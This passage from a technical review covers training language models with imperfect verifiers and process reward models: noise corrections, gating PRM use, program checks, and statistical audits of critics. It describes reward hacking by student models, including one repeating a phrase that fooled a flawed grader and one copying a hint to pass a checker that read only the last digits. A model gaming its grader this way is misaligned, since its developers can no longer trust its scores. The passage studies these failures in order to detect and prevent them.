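PRISM clearly improves J, and the middle row suggests that the paired training matters more than the added data. But PRISM makes a worse trade-off as a filter for whole traces. In the earlier example of ten-step traces with 5% of steps wrong, it would raise the share of kept traces that are flawless from 69% to 76%, but would discard 74% of flawless traces instead of 38%.

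PRISM also did not prevent the collapse of a small student trained only on PRM scores. Agrawal and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 42.5% on GSM8K with PRISM as its reward, compared with 31.2% with the original PRM and 71.1% when rewarded for correct answers.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a critic's mistakes are random and their rates are known, a developer can adjust the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) proposes two ways to do this.

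The backward correction recovers the true reward on average. A critic's expected reward is a + J·r, where a is the false-accept rate and r the true reward, so the corrected reward is

(verdict − a) / J.

With 20% false accepts and 10% false rejects, J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. An accepted response then gets a reward of 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, and a rejected one gets −0.29. Right responses average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0. The rewards also become more random, because the gap between acceptance and rejection is 1/J. At J = 0.1, each mistaken verdict would shift the reward by 10.

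The forward correction needs only the false-reject rate, b. For example, it can multiply the update for each accepted response by b and the update for each rejected response by b − 1. With b = 0.1, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9. The weights for right responses then average 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and those for wrong ones average −J, whatever the false-accept rate is. On average, training therefore pushes down only the wrong responses, which moves the student in the same direction as pushing up the right ones.

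In GRPO, developers have to apply either correction after normalising the rewards. Normalising removes any constant added to a group's rewards and any factor that multiplies them, so it would cancel a correction applied earlier.

To estimate b during training, Cai and colleagues have a small model recheck some rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of rejections is enough. In a test where the checker rejected right answers because of their format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains over an ordinary rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. A similar correction by El Mansouri and colleagues, which estimates the error rates first, gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics.

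These corrections fail when the errors in the labels match the student's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on this case. They replaced half of the answer keys with wrong answers from the student model and gave the correction the true error rates. Neither this correction nor four other improved training methods beat plain GRPO by more than two points across all the tests, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct keys. On database queries with real annotation errors, the corrected students scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on clean data, and one did clearly worse than it did without correction.

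The correction fails because it divides by the average J, although J varies between questions. In the earlier example, a wrong key matched the student's most common wrong answer on 10% of questions. J was −0.3 on those questions and averaged 0.87 overall. Dividing −0.3 by 0.87 gives −0.34, so the correction pushes the student slightly harder towards the wrong answer. A working correction would need the value of J for each question, and a developer who knew those values could fix the keys instead.

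### Using step scores only when every answer fails

If an answer key exists, training can rely less on the critic. Xie and colleagues kept a separate reward for right answers, and *VeriGate*, by Agrawal and colleagues, limits the critic's role further. When a group contains both right and wrong responses, the student trains by ordinary GRPO on the answers alone. The PRM supplies the reward only when every response is wrong, because the answers alone would then give GRPO no training signal. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter student got every response wrong on 46% of MATH problems.

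In those groups, each step's reward is the sum of the PRM's scores from that step to the end. The algorithm compares this sum with the average over all steps in the group. A habit therefore gives no advantage if it raises all of these sums by the same amount, but it could still be rewarded if it raises the score of each individual step, because it then adds more to the sums that cover more steps.

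| Reward for Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | AMC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
| One PRM score per response, always | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| One PRM score per response, only if all fail | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |
| PRM scores by step, always | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 |
| PRM scores by step, only if all fail (*VeriGate*) | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 |

Restricting the PRM was almost enough by itself to prevent the collapse. The improvement over training on answers alone is much less certain. The claimed gain of about 20% is an average of relative gains, and most of it comes from AMC, a set of competition problems that seems to have only 83 questions. Average accuracy across all six benchmarks rose by three percentage points. Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant without a PRM, did better on MATH-500, at 44.4%.

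Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a similar mixture on their hard problems. Right answers earned 1, and wrong ones earned up to 0.5, depending on how much of the solution came before the first error. The student scored 75.7% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% with the answer key alone, and each training step took about twice as long.

The restriction also means that the PRM is used on the problems where it is least reliable. On DAPO-MATH, a harder problem set, every response failed on 83% of problems, so the PRM would supply most of the training signal at first. Its influence shrinks as the student improves, because it is not used for any group that contains a right answer.

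Occasional use of a perfect grader helps only partly. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed grader with a perfect one. When they used the perfect grader every ten steps, runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the student kept producing the phrase that fooled the flawed grader.

### Replacing judgments with programs

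Some rubric items don't need a judge's opinion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this to questions about images. If an item concerns a definite value, such as the time shown on a clock, a language model copies the value from the student's response and a program compares it with the right one, while a judge assesses the other items.

The model that copies the value from the response isn't given the correct value, because it might otherwise report that value when the response doesn't contain it. The judge isn't given the image, for a similar reason. This is meant to address the "vacuous credit" that Fan and Yoon found. The rubric writer also must not turn a judgment into a yes-or-no value and call it a program check, since the language model would still be making the judgment.

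Across three training sets, a 30-billion-parameter student trained with the method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 benchmarks than one rewarded only for final answers. Yu and colleagues also report fewer exploitable false accepts in separate tests of the reward. But they used the benchmarks to choose the best checkpoint in each run. The method also added both rubric items and program checks, so the checks account for only part of the gain.

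Programs that check answers also make mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were equivalent to the right one but written differently. One remedy is to have a small model recheck only the answers the program rejects. In one test, this added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer.

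### Auditing the critic during training

A developer can't find false accepts by watching the rewards. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that even a complete record of the responses, verdicts and updates isn't enough, because the same record could have come from a run in which every accepted response was right. The developer also needs new information about which responses are correct.

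Correct labels for some of the responses can greatly reduce the harm from a faulty checker. In a toy task, a small model had to replace a series of digits, and the checker looked only at the last two. After GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were right. Moya and colleagues then added correct labels for a random quarter of the accepted responses and adjusted each update to make the known false accepts less likely. This raised the share of right responses to 95.2%. The model cheated in one simple way, by copying a hint, so a few labels were enough to show the whole pattern, but real critics' errors are more varied.

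An audit of a step critic begins with a random sample of steps from the student's current output. People label each step without seeing the critic's verdict, using the same rule for what counts as an error. Comparing their labels with the critic's verdicts shows how often the critic flags correct steps and how often it misses errors.

These rates are more precise when they come from more steps. A rate p measured on n independent steps has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the true rate is usually within about two standard errors of p. For a rate of 20%, that is about ±8 percentage points with 100 steps and ±4 with 400. The table gives 95% ranges from Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples.

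| Observed rate | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, all sampled steps count | 2% to 11% | 3% to 8% |
| 20%, all sampled steps count | 13% to 29% | 16% to 24% |
| 20% false accepts, when 5% of sampled steps are wrong | 4% to 62% | 8% to 42% |

The last row is the realistic case for false accepts, because only wrong steps count towards that rate. A sample of 400 steps would contain about 20 wrong ones, so people would have to label about 2,000 steps to find 100. Zhu and Kang found no mistakes in 100 of their judge's verdicts, but the true error rate could still be up to 3%. With no mistakes in 400 verdicts, the limit would be about 0.75%.

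Steps from the same solution also tend to share errors. If a sample takes nine steps from each solution and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, 400 steps carry as much information as about 154 independent ones. Taking fewer steps from more solutions helps, but labellers then read more text for each label. At the labelling rate for *Hard2Verify*, 400 steps would take over 100 hours, though easier problems should go faster.

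Small labelling mistakes can badly distort the measured false-accept rate. Suppose 5% of steps are wrong, the critic passes 20% of those, and it fails 5% of sound steps. If the labellers mark 2% of sound steps as wrong, the false-accept rate will appear to be 41% instead of 20%. A second person should therefore check every step on which the labeller and the critic disagree.

The audit should also report both rates by category, such as subject, difficulty and method of solution. An overall rate would not have revealed the problem that Yue and Vance found with former capitals, since only 17 of their 750 training questions were about them. A random sample of 400 questions would include about nine. Categories with an unusually high rejection rate are a good place to look, and they can be found without human labels. But each category needs its own sample. With 40 wrong steps in a category and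 an observed false-accept rate of 20%, the true rate could be from about 10% to 35%.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the student's output at the start and end of training. More frequent audits would be safer, because students in some experiments began exploiting a judge within 70 steps. But small audits can miss a gradual change. If the false-accept rate rises from 20% to 30%, two audits of 100 wrong steps each could easily fail to distinguish the rise from chance, while two of 400 each would show it clearly. Between full audits, people could check a few of the steps that score much higher than similar steps did earlier in training, since a new exploit is likely to appear there first.
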